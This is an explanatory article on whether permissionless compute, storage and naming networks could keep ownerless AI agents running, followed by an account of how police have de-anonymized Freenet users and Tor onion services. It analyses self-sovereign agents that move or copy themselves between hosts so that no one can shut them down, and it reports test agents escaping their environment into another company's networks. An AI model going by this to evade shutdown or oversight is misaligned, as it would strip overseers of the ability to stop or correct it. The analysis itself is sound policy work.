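# Decentralized compute, storage and naming networks as hosts for AI agents without owners

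## What it would mean for a host to be unable to refuse

A decentralized network is a group of computers, run by people and companies under no common control, that together supply services a single company would otherwise sell, such as processing power, file storage, web addresses and payments. Many of these networks are permissionless, meaning anyone can join or use them without approval from a central operator. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web, running code or buying services. Developers have been placing agents on permissionless networks since 2024, and some researchers now argue that an agent placed there could keep running after everyone responsible for it has gone. Such an agent would be ownerless, meaning no identifiable person controls its keys, money or running costs.

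An agent on an ordinary host runs in an account with a cloud company, and the company can close the account. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, ask of any system "who can decisively intervene" when something has to stop. For a cloud, their answer is the provider, which can terminate the machine, and a regulator, which can compel the provider. A permissionless network has no such account to close or company to compel, but somebody still owns every processor, disk and cable involved and can refuse to serve the agent. How much an owner's refusal matters depends on what the agent was getting from them.

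### What a running agent needs

An agent needs six things, and it needs all of them at once.

| Need | Who can ordinarily refuse it | Kind of network that offers it without a central operator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the trained model itself) | The model's developer, or a site that stores models | Peer-to-peer file storage |
| Processors to run the model | A cloud company | Marketplaces where owners of graphics processors rent them out |
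| Stored state, such as memory and settings | A cloud or storage company | Peer-to-peer file storage, with small records on a blockchain |
| Secret keys | Anyone with administrator access to the machine | Networks of machines with a sealed area that the machine's owner is meant to be unable to read |
| A reachable address | A hosting company or a seller of domain names | Tor, which hides a server's location, and blockchain name systems |
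| Money | A bank or payment company | Public blockchains |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Moonshot AI has published the weights of *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion of them. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than one graphics processor can hold, so an agent built on the model needs a whole server of expensive processors. Smaller models need less. Of the items on the list, published weights are probably the hardest for a host to withhold because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall them after release.

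An agent can also buy a model's answers from a seller instead of running a model itself. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), a speculative design project, mentions Venice.ai, which sells access to openly released models for cryptocurrency and requires no account. This removes the identity check, but it makes the agent depend on a single business again, which can stop selling.

Somebody has to pay for an agent's computation even if the host cannot refuse to run it. Most software costs almost nothing to run for another hour, but large models are an exception. In *On the Loose*, a September 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation and the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball calls the cost of computation the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can copy themselves. In his view, people would have to devise and enforce any other limit.

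### Blockchains, nodes and keys

Several entries in the table depend on blockchains. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes a blockchain as a ledger of signed transactions, with copies kept by many computers called nodes. Nodes group transactions into blocks, and each block contains a short fingerprint of the one before it. Altering an old entry therefore changes all the later fingerprints, which the other nodes detect. On a permissionless blockchain, anyone may publish the next block. To keep one person from taking over with thousands of fake nodes, the rules require publishers to use computing power or lock up money first.

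A user controls money on this ledger with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key produces signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them. Nodes check the signature and learn nothing else about the sender, since, as Yaga and colleagues note, the system has no way to connect a key with a real-world identity. A program can therefore hold money as well as a person can. A user who loses the private key loses the money permanently, and anyone who copies the key can spend all the money, which is why secret keys have their own row above. A host that can read an agent's key can therefore steal the agent's money.

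Some blockchains also store and run small programs, called smart contracts, but these cannot run the agent itself. All the nodes that execute a contract must reach the same result, the user pays for the execution, and the network cuts off any call that takes too long. A model with trillions of weights is far outside those limits. So when *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) refers to an "on-chain AI agent", the chain holds the agent's money, its identity and perhaps some records, while the model runs on somebody's processors.

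### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a decentralized host "cannot refuse" may be making any of three very different claims: that the protocol has no power to refuse, that no single node operator can end the service, or that nobody can end it.

Suppose that a network has forty node operators, the people and companies who run its machines. A customer posts a job and a payment, any operator may take the job, and the software that matches them has no step for approving or rejecting customers. The protocol therefore cannot refuse a job, but each operator can. If the job is an ownerless agent and each operator independently has a 90% chance of turning it down, the chance that all forty do so is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. The agent will almost certainly find a host, even though nearly every operator would rather not host it. The operator who takes it can later change their mind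 and, without anyone else's agreement, evict it by switching off the machine, where eviction means ending a workload against the wish of whoever placed it.

The 1.5% figure also holds only if all forty operators can run the job and each decides independently. If the agent needs a type of server that only four of them own, the chance that all four refuse is $0.9^{4}$, or about 66%. The calculation should therefore count only the operators that could run the job, which may be far fewer than the network's total. Operators will also not always decide independently. If they all use the same default blocklist, or all collect payment through one company, a single decision can block the agent at all forty. Such a payment company is a chokepoint, meaning a party whose refusal stops the service even though the network itself cannot refuse.

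Hu and Long define "permissionless compute" as computation that anyone, even a smart contract, can buy without an account or the consent of a company or jurisdiction. This definition covers only the purchase. The processor's owner must still agree to run the job and keep agreeing for as long as it runs.

A customer can protect itself from any single operator by paying several to run copies, or by arranging for a new one to take over when one quits. This has little to do with whether the protocol can refuse a customer. For example, a group of banks could run a ledger on twenty machines so that no one bank can stop it, under rules that still let the members vote to expel a user.

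The claim that nobody at all can end a service is much stronger, and even blockchains, the best case for it, don't quite support it. Yaga and colleagues call the saying that no one controls a blockchain "not strictly true". In 2016 an attacker exploited flaws in the DAO, a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million. By their account, a clear majority of users then agreed to move to a new version of the chain that returned the stolen funds. The old version continued as Ethereum Classic, so the override was only partial. In 2013 a faulty software release split Bitcoin into two competing chains, and the developers chose which one to keep, voiding some users' transactions on the other.

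Sources differ on how much block publishers can do short of that. Hu and Rong write that publishers cannot single out particular smart contracts without violating the protocol's rules. Yaga and colleagues write that a large enough group of colluding publishers can ignore transactions from specific users or entire countries. The second account seems closer to how the mechanism works. A transaction waits in a queue until a publisher picks it up, and a publisher who leaves it there has not produced an invalid block. One publisher acting alone only delays the transaction, since another will pick it up, but most publishers acting together could shut a user out.

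The NIST primer allows that a decentralized network may never shut down fully, because a few nodes can keep running. It adds that an attacker could easily overpower those few nodes and rewrite the record, so the chain's survival would do little for an agent with money on it.

Writers on the subject move fairly freely between the three claims. Hu and Fangting describe infrastructure designed so that no one can shut an agent down, but later in the same paper they expect control to move to the boundary. There, websites delist the agent, companies that issue stablecoins (crypto tokens tied to a currency) freeze its funds, and outside data services stop answering it, which together amount to shutting it down or come close.

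### Self-sovereign agents and infrastructural hardness

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep itself going, and that plans, decides and acts online without needing a human to take part along the way. The definition requires four properties, which suggest what an agent would need to make use of such hosts. Operational independence means doing tasks without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means getting and spending enough money or computing credit to continue without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means being able to move or copy itself between hosts, so that shutdown by any single actor becomes difficult in practice. Adaptive capability means changing its behavior or tools when conditions change.

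The paper arranges these into four levels. A Level 1 agent uses tools over long tasks but runs on a sponsor's accounts, and the sponsor can stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials. A Level 2 agent holds its own funds and earns at least what it spends. It still depends on one host or one account that required an identity check, so whoever shuts down that instance disables the agent, however much money it has. A Level 3 agent can abandon any host by renting new machines, transferring its keys, policies and memory, and resuming there. It lasts as long as new copies appear faster than others take them down. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and deploy them. In April 2026 the paper still referred to the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents.

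Persistence in this sense means that no single operator can stop the agent. The definition leaves open whether everyone acting together could, and it doesn't require a permissionless network. Qu and colleagues mostly describe copies spread over ordinary cloud providers, each of which could refuse to host the agent. Permissionless networks might add a way around identity checks, which an earlier draft by Qu and colleagues lists, along with bans on automated accounts, as a significant barrier to long-term operation.

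A self-sovereign agent may also have an owner, or something close to one. The paper describes three arrangements for the copies an agent makes. Each copy may keep its own wallet, which excludes the developer entirely. All copies may share a wallet with the developer, who can restrain them by withdrawing the money. Or each copy may keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus into a shared one, as a kind of tax. The paper predicts that the versions that pay the developer will come first, because developers want to be paid.

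Hu and Rong grade the infrastructure an agent runs on, rather than the agent itself as Qu and colleagues do. They define infrastructural hardness as the degree to which technical systems resist "unilateral intervention, termination, or collapse". It ranges from a centralized service with a known operator to a system in which no single party, including the original developers, can override what happens. Hardness depends, among other things, on how many nodes do the work and in how many places, whether the agent alone controls its keys, and whether anyone can change the code after deployment. Hu and Rong distinguish hardness from autonomy. A very capable agent on a commercial cloud is autonomous but has almost no protection from its host, while a simple program that follows rigid rules on a large blockchain may be very hard to stop.

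Hardness has no unit, and the paper gives no rule for combining it across the six layers it describes, which run from undersea cables at the bottom to the agent at the top. The paper says an agent gains protection from each layer "while remaining vulnerable to failures at any layer". If so, the weakest layer should count for more than the average. If only one operator will rent processors to an agent, the agent is only as safe as that supply, even with its money on a blockchain and its keys in a sealed processor. The paper identifies two kinds of leverage that remain even when hardness is high. Agents depend economically on token markets and compute providers, and many parties acting together can do what one party cannot.

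### Ownerless and harmful are different things

Ball distinguishes "self-sovereign" agents from "rogue" ones, and gives an example of agents that were only rogue. In July 2026 (the month given in Elmira's *When AI Escapes*), agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and got into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human had approved this or knew of it. The agents did harm, but they had an owner throughout. Their weights never left OpenAI's computers, and as a last resort somebody could have unplugged the right machine. An agent that pays its own server bills with lawful freelance work would be self-sovereign but not rogue. Ball thinks that banning all self-sovereign agents would push the lawful ones into crime, and would prefer a system of persistent identifiers under which others could freeze the assets of the criminal ones.

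An agent can lose its owner in many ways that involve no ill will. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) calls an agent untethered when there is no workable way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. Some people set agents free on purpose, but a creator may also die or disappear, or a chain of agents that start other agents may grow too long to trace. Hu and Fangting add lost keys and online collectives whose members drift away. The blockchain doesn't record the loss and payments from the agent's wallet continue, so the difference shows only when something goes wrong and there is nobody to contact. This seems a good reason to care about ownerless agents even if most of them are harmless.

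### What to ask of each network

Whether a network could keep such an agent running depends on who can stop the service: one operator, a majority of operators, or whoever controls a chokepoint outside the network. It depends just as much on how they would learn about the agent. In the invented network above, every operator looked at the job before declining. Hu and Rong point out that an operator who rents out a sealed processor cannot see what runs inside. The freedom to refuse is of little use to an operator who doesn't know what they are hosting, so someone else has to notice the agent's effects and trace them to the machine.

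The users who reversed the DAO theft had to agree among themselves and then move to new software. That process may be fast enough to recover stolen money but far too slow to stop an agent that can start a copy on another host within hours.

Funding alone may not bring a stopped service back. Hu and Fangting say that an on-chain agent cannot die and can only go bankrupt, since anyone may top up its wallet decades later and revive it. That is about right for a smart contract and its balance, provided the chain is still running. But reviving an agent that runs on a model also requires that someone kept the weights, which is likely if they were public, and the agent's memory and private key. If the only copy of the key was in a sealed processor that its owner has since thrown away, refilling the wallet will not restart the agent.

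## Freenet, I2P and ZeroNet since 2000: storage that operators cannot read or recall

File storage was among the first of an agent's six needs that volunteers met without a central operator. In 2000, Ian Clarke and several other programmers released Freenet, free software that pools disk space on its users' computers and tries to hide who publishes and who downloads each file. The project is now called Hyphanet, though courts and most researchers still use the old name. I2P followed in 2003 and ZeroNet in 2015, with quite different designs. People have used Freenet and I2P in particular for things that most of the networks' volunteers would never have agreed to host.

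### How Freenet stores a file

To publish a file, a user gives it to the Freenet program on their own computer. As Xu, Yang and colleagues explain in *A De-anonymization Attack against Downloaders in Freenet*, the program cuts the file into 32-kilobyte blocks, encrypts each block and computes a key for it. The key includes a hash (a short fingerprint of the block) and the code needed to decrypt the block. The program then lists all the keys in an index. If the index is longer than one block, the program splits and indexes it in the same way, until a single short key leads to the whole file. The user can then post that key on a forum or send it to a friend.

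The hash also determines where a block goes. Every Freenet node has a random position between 0 and 1 on an imaginary ring, and each block's hash corresponds to a point on that ring. A node passes the block to the neighbour that appears closest to that point, based on the positions of the neighbour and its own neighbours. The next node does the same. A counter travels with the block, starting at 18 and normally dropping by one at each step until it reaches zero. Once the counter has dropped to 16, any node on the route keeps a copy if it is closer to the block's point than the previous node.

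Downloads follow the same kind of route. The downloader's node requests a block from a neighbour, and each node that doesn't have the block forwards the request. When the request reaches a node that has the block, that node sends it back along the route, and the nodes on the way store copies. *A Survey on Routing in Anonymous Communication Protocols* (2016) traces this copying to the original design by Clarke and colleagues, and lists plausible deniability as the other main feature. A node operator can credibly claim not to know what is on the disk, or whether a neighbour's request was its own or forwarded for another node.

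Freenet has no delete command, so a publisher cannot withdraw a file. When disks fill up, nodes discard the least popular content, according to *Black Ice* (2013), a police paper on Freenet. A file can therefore stay for years if people keep requesting it, but the publisher cannot guarantee that it will last, because a file that nobody requests eventually disappears. Even downloading a file just to check whether it is still there creates new copies of it.

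Operators can't read the blocks they store, but they could recognize some of them by their hashes. According to Judge Thompson's (2026) US appeals court ruling in *United States v. Eric Robert Johnson*, a police task force in Pennsylvania keeps a library of hashes of blocks from known abuse files. An operator with that library could in principle drop every matching block. This would remove only the operator's own copies, and the next download that passed through a neighbour would make more copies.

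Freenet is weaker in how its nodes connect than in how it stores data. A new node finds others by contacting a few known seed nodes, which somebody has to run. In the standard mode, Opennet, it then connects to strangers, who can each see its IP address. In the other mode, Darknet, a node connects only to people its user has chosen.

### I2P and ZeroNet

I2P, the Invisible Internet Project, carries its users' traffic but does not store their data. Users' computers relay data for one another, and each user's software builds tunnels, which are chains of a few relays with a layer of encryption for each. A relay learns only which computers come immediately before and after it. A website and its visitors connect through their own tunnels, so neither side learns where the other is. Tor works on a similar principle. The site runs on a machine that its operator owns or rents, and goes offline when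 that machine does.

A ZeroNet site is a folder of files whose address is a public key. The owner signs every change with the matching private key. Visitors' computers download the files, check the signature and pass them on to later visitors, so the site stays up as long as somebody with a copy is online. Because visitors can read and delete their copies, ZeroNet protects unpopular content much less than Freenet does. ZeroNet's original developer stopped publishing updates in the early 2020s, leaving volunteers to maintain their own versions.

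### How police identify people on Freenet

Freenet attracted people who share sexual abuse images of children. In *Statistical Detection of Downloaders in Freenet* (2017), Brian Levine of the University of Massachusetts and colleagues examined 70,000 file indexes from forums devoted to such abuse and found that about 35% of all Freenet traffic was for those files. Police could not delete the files, so they investigated the people requesting them.

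Levine built a modified version of Freenet for this purpose, called Freenet Roundup. It behaves like an ordinary Opennet node, receiving and relaying strangers' requests, but it also logs them. According to Thompson, the system first discards any request whose counter has fallen below 16, since the sender is very unlikely to have started it, and then compares the remaining hashes with the task force's library. A match shows that the sender asked for part of a known abuse file, but the sender may only have been relaying somebody else's request without knowing what it was.

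A Freenet node that receives a request with a counter of 18 lowers it only half the time, so the counter alone can't show whether the request came straight from the person who wanted the file. Freenet's designers chose this because, if the counter always started at 18 and dropped at each step, any request arriving with an 18 would have come straight from that person. In *Police departments tracking efforts based on false statistics*, the Freenet Project argues that an earlier method from police in Missouri relied on a false assumption about these counters. It calculates that at least 83% of that method's identifications would have been wrong.

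Levine's method counts requests instead. Suppose a file has $N$ blocks and the person downloading it has $g$ neighbours. If Freenet divides the requests evenly, each neighbour receives about $N/g$ of them. A neighbour that has none of the blocks forwards its share to its own $h$ neighbours, so each of those receives about $N/(gh)$. Judge Kelly (2020), in *United States v. Alden Dickerman*, repeats an investigator's example with 1,000 blocks and ten neighbours each, in which a police node receives about 100 requests if it is next to the downloader and about ten if it is next to a relay.

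In a real case the police see one sender and must infer whether that sender wanted the file or was relaying requests for a stranger. They know how many neighbours the sender has, $h$, because Freenet nodes transmit that number in normal operation. If the sender wanted the file, the police node should receive about $N/h$ requests. If the sender was relaying for a stranger with $g$ neighbours, it should receive about $N/(gh)$. The two predictions differ by a factor of $g$, which the police don't know because they cannot see the stranger. In the example, a stranger with ten neighbours would produce ten requests at the police node, easy to tell from the 100 expected from a downloader. A stranger with two neighbours would produce 50, and one with a single neighbour would produce 100, making the relay indistinguishable from a downloader. The method's accuracy therefore depends partly on how many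 poorly connected nodes Freenet has.

Levine and colleagues turned this comparison into a Bayesian test, which weighs how probable the observed count would be under each explanation. The test needs only one passive police node. They also considered relays that carry requests from several downloaders at once, and concluded that the combined traffic was not a significant source of false positives.

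### The dispute over the error rate

The 2017 paper gives a false positive rate of about 2%, measured on real Freenet traffic, meaning that the test mistakes about 2% of relays for downloaders. Levine later testified that the rate was no more than 2.3%. The number of innocent people flagged also depends on how many relays the police observe. If they logged 1,000 relays and 50 downloaders, for example, a 2% rate would flag 20 innocent relays, compared with two at a rate of 0.2%. At the 2% rate, more than a quarter of the people flagged would be innocent even if the test caught every downloader.

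The Freenet Project rejects the 2017 figure. *The discredited Levine 2017 approach is still used* objects that Freenet doesn't divide requests evenly among neighbours. Nodes choose where to send each request by position on the ring, and Xu and colleagues describe the software the same way. They add that about 70% of a node's neighbours sit within 0.01 of it on the ring. Blocks can fall anywhere on the ring, so there is no obvious reason why each neighbour should get an equal share of requests.

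The project also complains that the model leaves out how many neighbours the police node has. Because a node's routing takes its neighbours' neighbours into account, a police node with many connections will seem close to many blocks and should attract more than an even share of requests. A relay next to it might then send it far more than $N/(gh)$ requests and be mistaken for the original requester.

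Another objection is to how Levine and colleagues measured the 2%. The project says they counted an error only when requests for the same file reached them both with a counter of 16 and with a counter of 17 or 18. Requests from one node nearly always take the same route and arrive with the same counter, so most errors would not have been counted. If that is right, the 2% mostly reflects how often routes changed or two people wanted the same file at once.

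The project says Levine's group changed its method in response. Its next paper, *A Forensically Sound Method of Identifying Downloaders and Uploaders in Freenet* (2020), gives a false positive rate of 0.2% for downloaders, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points, again based on actual requests for abuse material. For uploaders the rate is 0.9%, plus or minus 1.8 points, and the test identifies only 44% of them. The project calls some claims in the new paper obviously false and says the group still defends the 2017 method in court. An FBI agent was still using the 2017 formula in January 2022 to apply for a search warrant.

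Other evidence suggests the basic signal is real, even if the exact rate is uncertain. Xu and colleagues, who work at Chinese universities and were not involved in the dispute, write that Levine's method exposed "a fundamental design defect" in Freenet. In the Dickerman case, officers knew that every similar Freenet investigation by the same investigator had turned up abuse material. Kelly doesn't give the number of investigations, so this can't replace a measured error rate. Still, it would be surprising if most of the people the test flagged were innocent.

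In 2024, Xu and colleagues presented a different way of identifying downloaders. After delivering a block, a node normally sends a follow-up message that helps Freenet reorganize its connections. If an attacking node withholds that message, a relay waits two minutes and then sends back a notice ending the exchange, whereas a downloader sends nothing. In tests on the real network, this identified every downloader whose node used the default bandwidth limit or less, with almost no false positives. Freenet's developers fixed the flaw, which came from one inconsistent step in the software, after the researchers reported it. Levine's counting method is harder to block with a patch because a downloader has to ask its neighbours for many blocks in any case.

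### What US courts decided

According to the 2020 paper, courts had "uniformly upheld" the method's use in the federal cases its authors took part in. But a court can allow the evidence without deciding whether the requests justified a search, as a federal appeals court did in *Dickerman* in March 2020. A detective in that case had told a state judge that one computer requested 69 blocks of an abuse file within two minutes, without explaining why that number pointed to a downloader. The judge signed the warrant and later testified that some of the technical details were "Greek" to him. The appeals court upheld the use of the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

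Another appeals court did decide that question in June 2026. Police had logged requests from Robert Daigle's home for three known abuse files within ten minutes. *United States of America v. Robert Daigle* (Rikelman, 2026) held that this was enough for a warrant. Freenet has no search function, so a user must find a file's key and enter it, and three such requests in quick succession were unlikely to be an accident. The legal standard is a "fair probability" of finding evidence, which can be less than 50%. That leaves plenty of room for error in the formula, and the case had no hearing at which anyone could have tested it.

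A month later, the same court considered whether the police needed a warrant to log the requests. Eric Johnson argued that Freenet had promised him anonymity and that only a government had the resources to break it. The court ruled against him because he had connected to strangers in Opennet mode after the software warned him that someone with moderate resources might trace him, so he could not reasonably expect the requests to stay private. A footnote in the *Johnson* opinion leaves open whether the same would hold in Darknet mode.

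In Johnson's case, the police traced the logged IP address to Verizon, his internet provider, and through Verizon found his name and house. If an agent on a rented server fetched a known file over Freenet, the same steps would lead the police to the hosting company, which could switch the agent off even if it had no owner.

### The botnet that swamped I2P

I2P's worst trouble in 2026 came from Kimwolf, a botnet of millions of hijacked TV boxes, digital picture frames and home routers that criminals control remotely. Security companies and network operators were working together to take down its control servers. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Benjamin Brundage, whose company tracks the botnet, as saying that its operators were experimenting with I2P and Tor as backup channels.

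On February 3, I2P users began reporting that tens of thousands of new nodes had joined and could not pass on data. Real users could no longer connect, and one said their router froze whenever it had more than 60,000 connections. The same day, Kimwolf's operators wrote in their chat channel that they had accidentally disrupted I2P while trying to add 700,000 infected devices to it. That figure is the operators' own, but even a tenth of it would have been several times the network's normal size, which Lance James, I2P's original founder, put at 15,000 to 20,000 devices on any given day.

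In a Sybil attack, one party runs a mass of false identities on a network. Attackers usually do this to spy on the network or take it over, but Kimwolf's operators seem to have wanted I2P to keep working. By James's estimate, I2P was still running at roughly half its normal capacity about a week later. Other services suffered too. *Attack on I2P* (b10c, 2026) reported that a monitoring node's list of I2P addresses where it had reached other Bitcoin nodes had been shrinking slowly since the day the flood began.

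I2P's developers could not remove the bots centrally, so they relied on a software update, version 2.11.0, which James expected to make the network more stable. The update also turned on encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, according to *I2P 2.11.0 Ships Post-Quantum Crypto After Botnet Siege*. Kimwolf's operators meanwhile lost more than 600,000 devices through what Brundage called a rookie mistake. Krebs on Security found no reports of similar widespread disruption on Tor.

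An agent that ran a few copies of itself behind I2P would not strain the network this way, but one that ran hundreds of thousands of copies, each joining as a node, could ruin the network for itself and everyone else. How well a small volunteer network can protect an agent therefore depends partly on how heavily the agent uses it.

### What an agent could keep there

Freenet could store an agent's files but would be poorly suited to very large ones. A 1.4-terabyte model like *Kimi K3* would take up about 43 million blocks of 32 kilobytes each. If 99.9% of them survived, about 43,000 would be missing. Freenet adds spare blocks that can replace some losses, but the downloader would still have to request tens of millions of blocks through chains of volunteers' home computers. According to the University of Massachusetts lecture notes *Intro to Freenet*, the designers gave anonymity and resistance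 to censorship priority over speed. Ordinary download sites would be far more practical for published weights as long as any still offered the model.

An agent's memory and settings would fit more easily, since they might take up only a few megabytes. But Freenet keeps the files that people request, and probably nobody but the agent would request its memory. If the agent stopped for long enough, its backup would gradually disappear, and somebody trying to revive the agent a year later might find nothing to restore. Freenet is therefore much better at preserving a leaked document that thousands of people want than one agent's private records.

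ZeroNet and Freenet can also carry an agent's public pages, such as a description of its services, and the owner of the private key can publish new versions. Neither is suited to answering a customer within seconds. I2P is, because an I2P site is a live program, but the agent has to get a machine to run it on from somewhere else. Whoever owns that machine can still switch it off, and I2P's tunnels only make it harder for outsiders to identify the owner and ask for a shutdown. None of the three networks supplies a processor to run a model on.

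## Tor onion services since 2004: how they work and how they have been located

Tor is the most popular of the volunteer-run networks that hide who is communicating with whom. Like I2P, it passes data through a chain of relays, normally three, with a layer of encryption for each. Since 2004, Tor has also let people run onion services (once called hidden services), which are websites or other programs that visitors can reach only through Tor, without seeing where they are hosted.

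An onion service, like an I2P site, would give an agent the reachable address it needs but not a machine to run on. Police have located many of the machines behind onion services, and court files and research papers explain some of the methods fairly well.

### How an onion service works

The operator's software first creates a public and a private key. According to the Tor Project, which develops Tor, the service's address is its public key, so onion addresses look like long strings of random characters. Companies don't issue these addresses and so can't cancel them.

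The software then sets up a few relays as introduction points, which take messages from new visitors. It connects to each through a chain of three relays, called a circuit, which hides the service's location from the introduction point. It lists the introduction points in a short file called a descriptor, signs the file and uploads it to relays that serve as a directory.

A visitor who has the address fetches the descriptor and checks its signature against the address. The visitor's software picks another relay as a meeting place, called the rendezvous point, and leaves a one-time secret there. It then tells the service, through an introduction point, which relay it picked and what the secret is. The service builds its own circuit to the rendezvous point and presents the secret, and the rendezvous point then passes encrypted messages between the two sides. Each side chooses three of the six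 relays between them. The traffic never leaves Tor, so it doesn't pass through exit relays, whose operators police have sometimes prosecuted.

According to the early design note *How to make rendezvous points work*, one reason for this detour is that relays that advertise a service never hold its files, so their operators don't end up serving, for example, Nazi propaganda in France.

The first relay in each of the service's circuits learns the service's real IP address. If the service chose a new first relay for each visitor, an attacker could run a relay and keep connecting until the service chose it. Researchers demonstrated this attack in 2006, and Tor responded with guards, which are first relays that a service keeps for a long time. In 2013, each service had three guards and kept each for 30 to 60 days.

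### Attackers who run their own relays

Anyone may run a Tor relay, including someone who wants to find an onion service. *Trawling for Tor Hidden Services* (Biryukov, Pustogarov and Weinmann, 2013) describes how to do this and estimates the cost. The attacker rents servers, runs them as guards, and repeatedly connects to the target through a rendezvous point that the attacker also controls. The rendezvous point sends a distinctive burst of data towards the service. If one of the attacker's guards carries that burst, the machine it passes the burst to is the service. The researchers recorded 748,846 ordinary circuits and found the same pattern in none of them.

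A server that cost €45 a month had about a 0.6% chance of being the relay a service chose each time it needed a guard, so 23 such servers had a 13.8% chance. A service with three guards that each last 45 days on average makes about 16 choices in eight months. The chance that at least one falls on the attacker is then

$$1-(1-0.138)^{16}\approx 0.91$$

which agrees with the paper's figure of more than 90%. The total cost was €8,280, or about $11,000, and the same servers could search for any number of other services at the same time.

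An attacker can also identify a service's guard relays, then hack them, watch their network connections or get a court order for their operators' records. Biryukov and colleagues tested whether they could identify the guards of two services of their own. In one test, they forced the service to make about 36,000 connections in 80 minutes and identified all three guards.

An attacker could also block a service without finding it. Six directory relays held each service's descriptor on a given day, and anyone could calculate their positions in the directory in advance. An attacker who placed relays at those positions could withhold the descriptor. The researchers proposed making the positions unpredictable. They also showed that an attacker could collect the descriptors of all onion services in about two days for less than $100. A second paper, *Content and popularity analysis of Tor hidden services*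 (Biryukov, Pustogarov and colleagues, 2014), studied 39,824 descriptors gathered this way.

Tor later redesigned the protocol. Services now sign their descriptors with "blinded" keys derived from their main key, according to the Tor Project's *Protocol overview*. A directory relay can no longer tell which address a descriptor belongs to unless it already knows that address.

Somebody attacked the live network in early 2014, before that redesign. *Tor security advisory*, by the Tor developer arma (2014), describes about 115 relays that joined on January 30 and made up 6.4% of Tor's guard capacity. Tor's monitoring software flagged them immediately, but the developers decided that they were too small a share of the network to worry about. When a service uploaded its descriptor to one of these relays acting as a directory, the relay encoded the service's name in the headers of the messages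 it sent back. If the service's guard also belonged to the attacker, the attacker read the name there and matched it to the service's IP address.

The developers removed the relays on July 4, after five months. If services were still replacing guards at the 2013 rate, each would have chosen a guard about ten times in that period, with a chance of roughly $1-0.936^{10}$, or 48%, of picking at least one of the attacker's relays. To locate a service, the attacker also had to control one of its directory relays while the service was using that guard, so the share of services located was probably lower.

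The attacker was very likely Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and its results reached the FBI. Motherboard found a search warrant in which an agent wrote that a source had supplied "reliable IP addresses" for onion services from January to July 2014. The source's information led the FBI to the servers of Silk Road 2.0, a drug market, and then to at least seventeen other black markets. In the case of a Silk Road 2.0 staff member, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Defendant’s Motion to Compel* (2016) confirmed that the institute had recorded his IP address while running computers on Tor. The Defense Department had funded the research, and the FBI obtained the address with a subpoena. The judge ruled that Tor users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their IP addresses, because they disclose those addresses to strangers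 who run relays.

Who directed the work is still disputed. Motherboard reported that the Tor Project claimed the researchers had received at least $1 million to work with the FBI, and that its director attributed the figure to "friends in the security community".

In November 2014, police in several countries seized a large group of onion services in Operation Onymous. Early reports put the total at 400 services, and later ones at hundreds of addresses belonging to about 27 sites. *276 seized onion addresses from Operation Onymous identified* (Cubrilovic, 2014) found that most of those addresses led to scams or copies of other sites. The Tor Project's *Thoughts and Concerns about Operation Onymous* lists several ways police might have found the servers, including careless operators, bugs in the websites, leaks from Bitcoin software and the relay attack earlier that year. The developers could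 not confirm any of them.

SecurityWeek, citing a Bulgarian government statement, reported that one Bulgarian company had hosted 129 of the seized services. Police may therefore have located that company's machines and found many services on them, which would have taken far less work than 129 separate attacks on Tor. This can't explain every seizure, since the German company Hetzner hosted another seized site, Doxbin.

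After the relay attack, Tor's developers blocked the header trick and prepared to move users from three guards to one. If that guard were replaced as often as before, making the 16 guard choices in the 2013 calculation would take two years instead of eight months. But arma warned that an attacker who only compared the timing and volume of traffic at both ends would probably have succeeded too, and that nobody had found a general solution to this problem.

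### Servers that exposed their own address

Investigators can locate an onion service without attacking Tor if its server is also reachable outside Tor. Playpen, a forum for child abuse images, ran on a badly configured server whose real IP address was visible on the ordinary internet, according to *Operation Pacifier* (2017). In December 2014, a foreign police agency gave the FBI an IP address it suspected was Playpen's. The FBI then searched a hosting company in North Carolina, as Justia's *United States v. Moorehead* (2019) recounts. By early 2015, the FBI had a copy of the server, according to the court opinion *Memorandum and Order*.

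The FBI ran Playpen from its own server in Virginia for two weeks. It still couldn't see who the visitors were, so it sent their computers software that reported their IP addresses. Anyone who copies a service's private key can run the service at the same address from another machine, so locating a server may let police take over the service and learn about its customers.

How the foreign agency found the server is less clear. The affidavit quoted in Motherboard's *Here Is the Warrant the FBI Used* mentions only that the agency suspected the address. The FBI gave a similar explanation for the original Silk Road, which it closed in 2013, saying that the login page had revealed the server's address. Some security specialists doubted that the steps the agents described could have revealed it.

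Accounts also differ on how investigators located the server of Welcome to Video, an abuse site run from South Korea. A US official quoted by Silicon Republic credited the "sophisticated tracing of bitcoin transactions". According to another account, the code of the site's pages contained its IP address. Both could be true, with one method confirming the other's result. If tracing payments was enough by itself, hiding the server's network address would do little for an agent that paid its hosting company from the same wallet its customers paid into. Anyone can follow those payments on a public blockchain, but they would still need the hosting company or an exchange to link a wallet to a machine.

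### What the hosting company did in the Freedom Hosting case

Freedom Hosting hosted other people's onion sites, mostly for free. It ran from July 2008 to July 2013 and carried more than 200 child abuse sites, according to The Record's *Freedom Hosting admin gets 27 years in prison for hosting child pornography*. An FBI agent's affidavit in *Amended Criminal Complaint* (Daniels, 2013) shows how much a company renting out a server could do once the FBI had an IP address.

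The address belonged to OVH, a hosting company in Roubaix, France. The FBI requested OVH's records through a legal assistance treaty, and OVH identified the customer as Eric Marques. He had rented nearly 400 servers and paid for this one with a debit card in his own name. On July 22, 2013, OVH took the server offline so that investigators could copy it. Freedom Hosting and the two abuse sites the FBI was watching became unreachable at once and came back after the server was running again.

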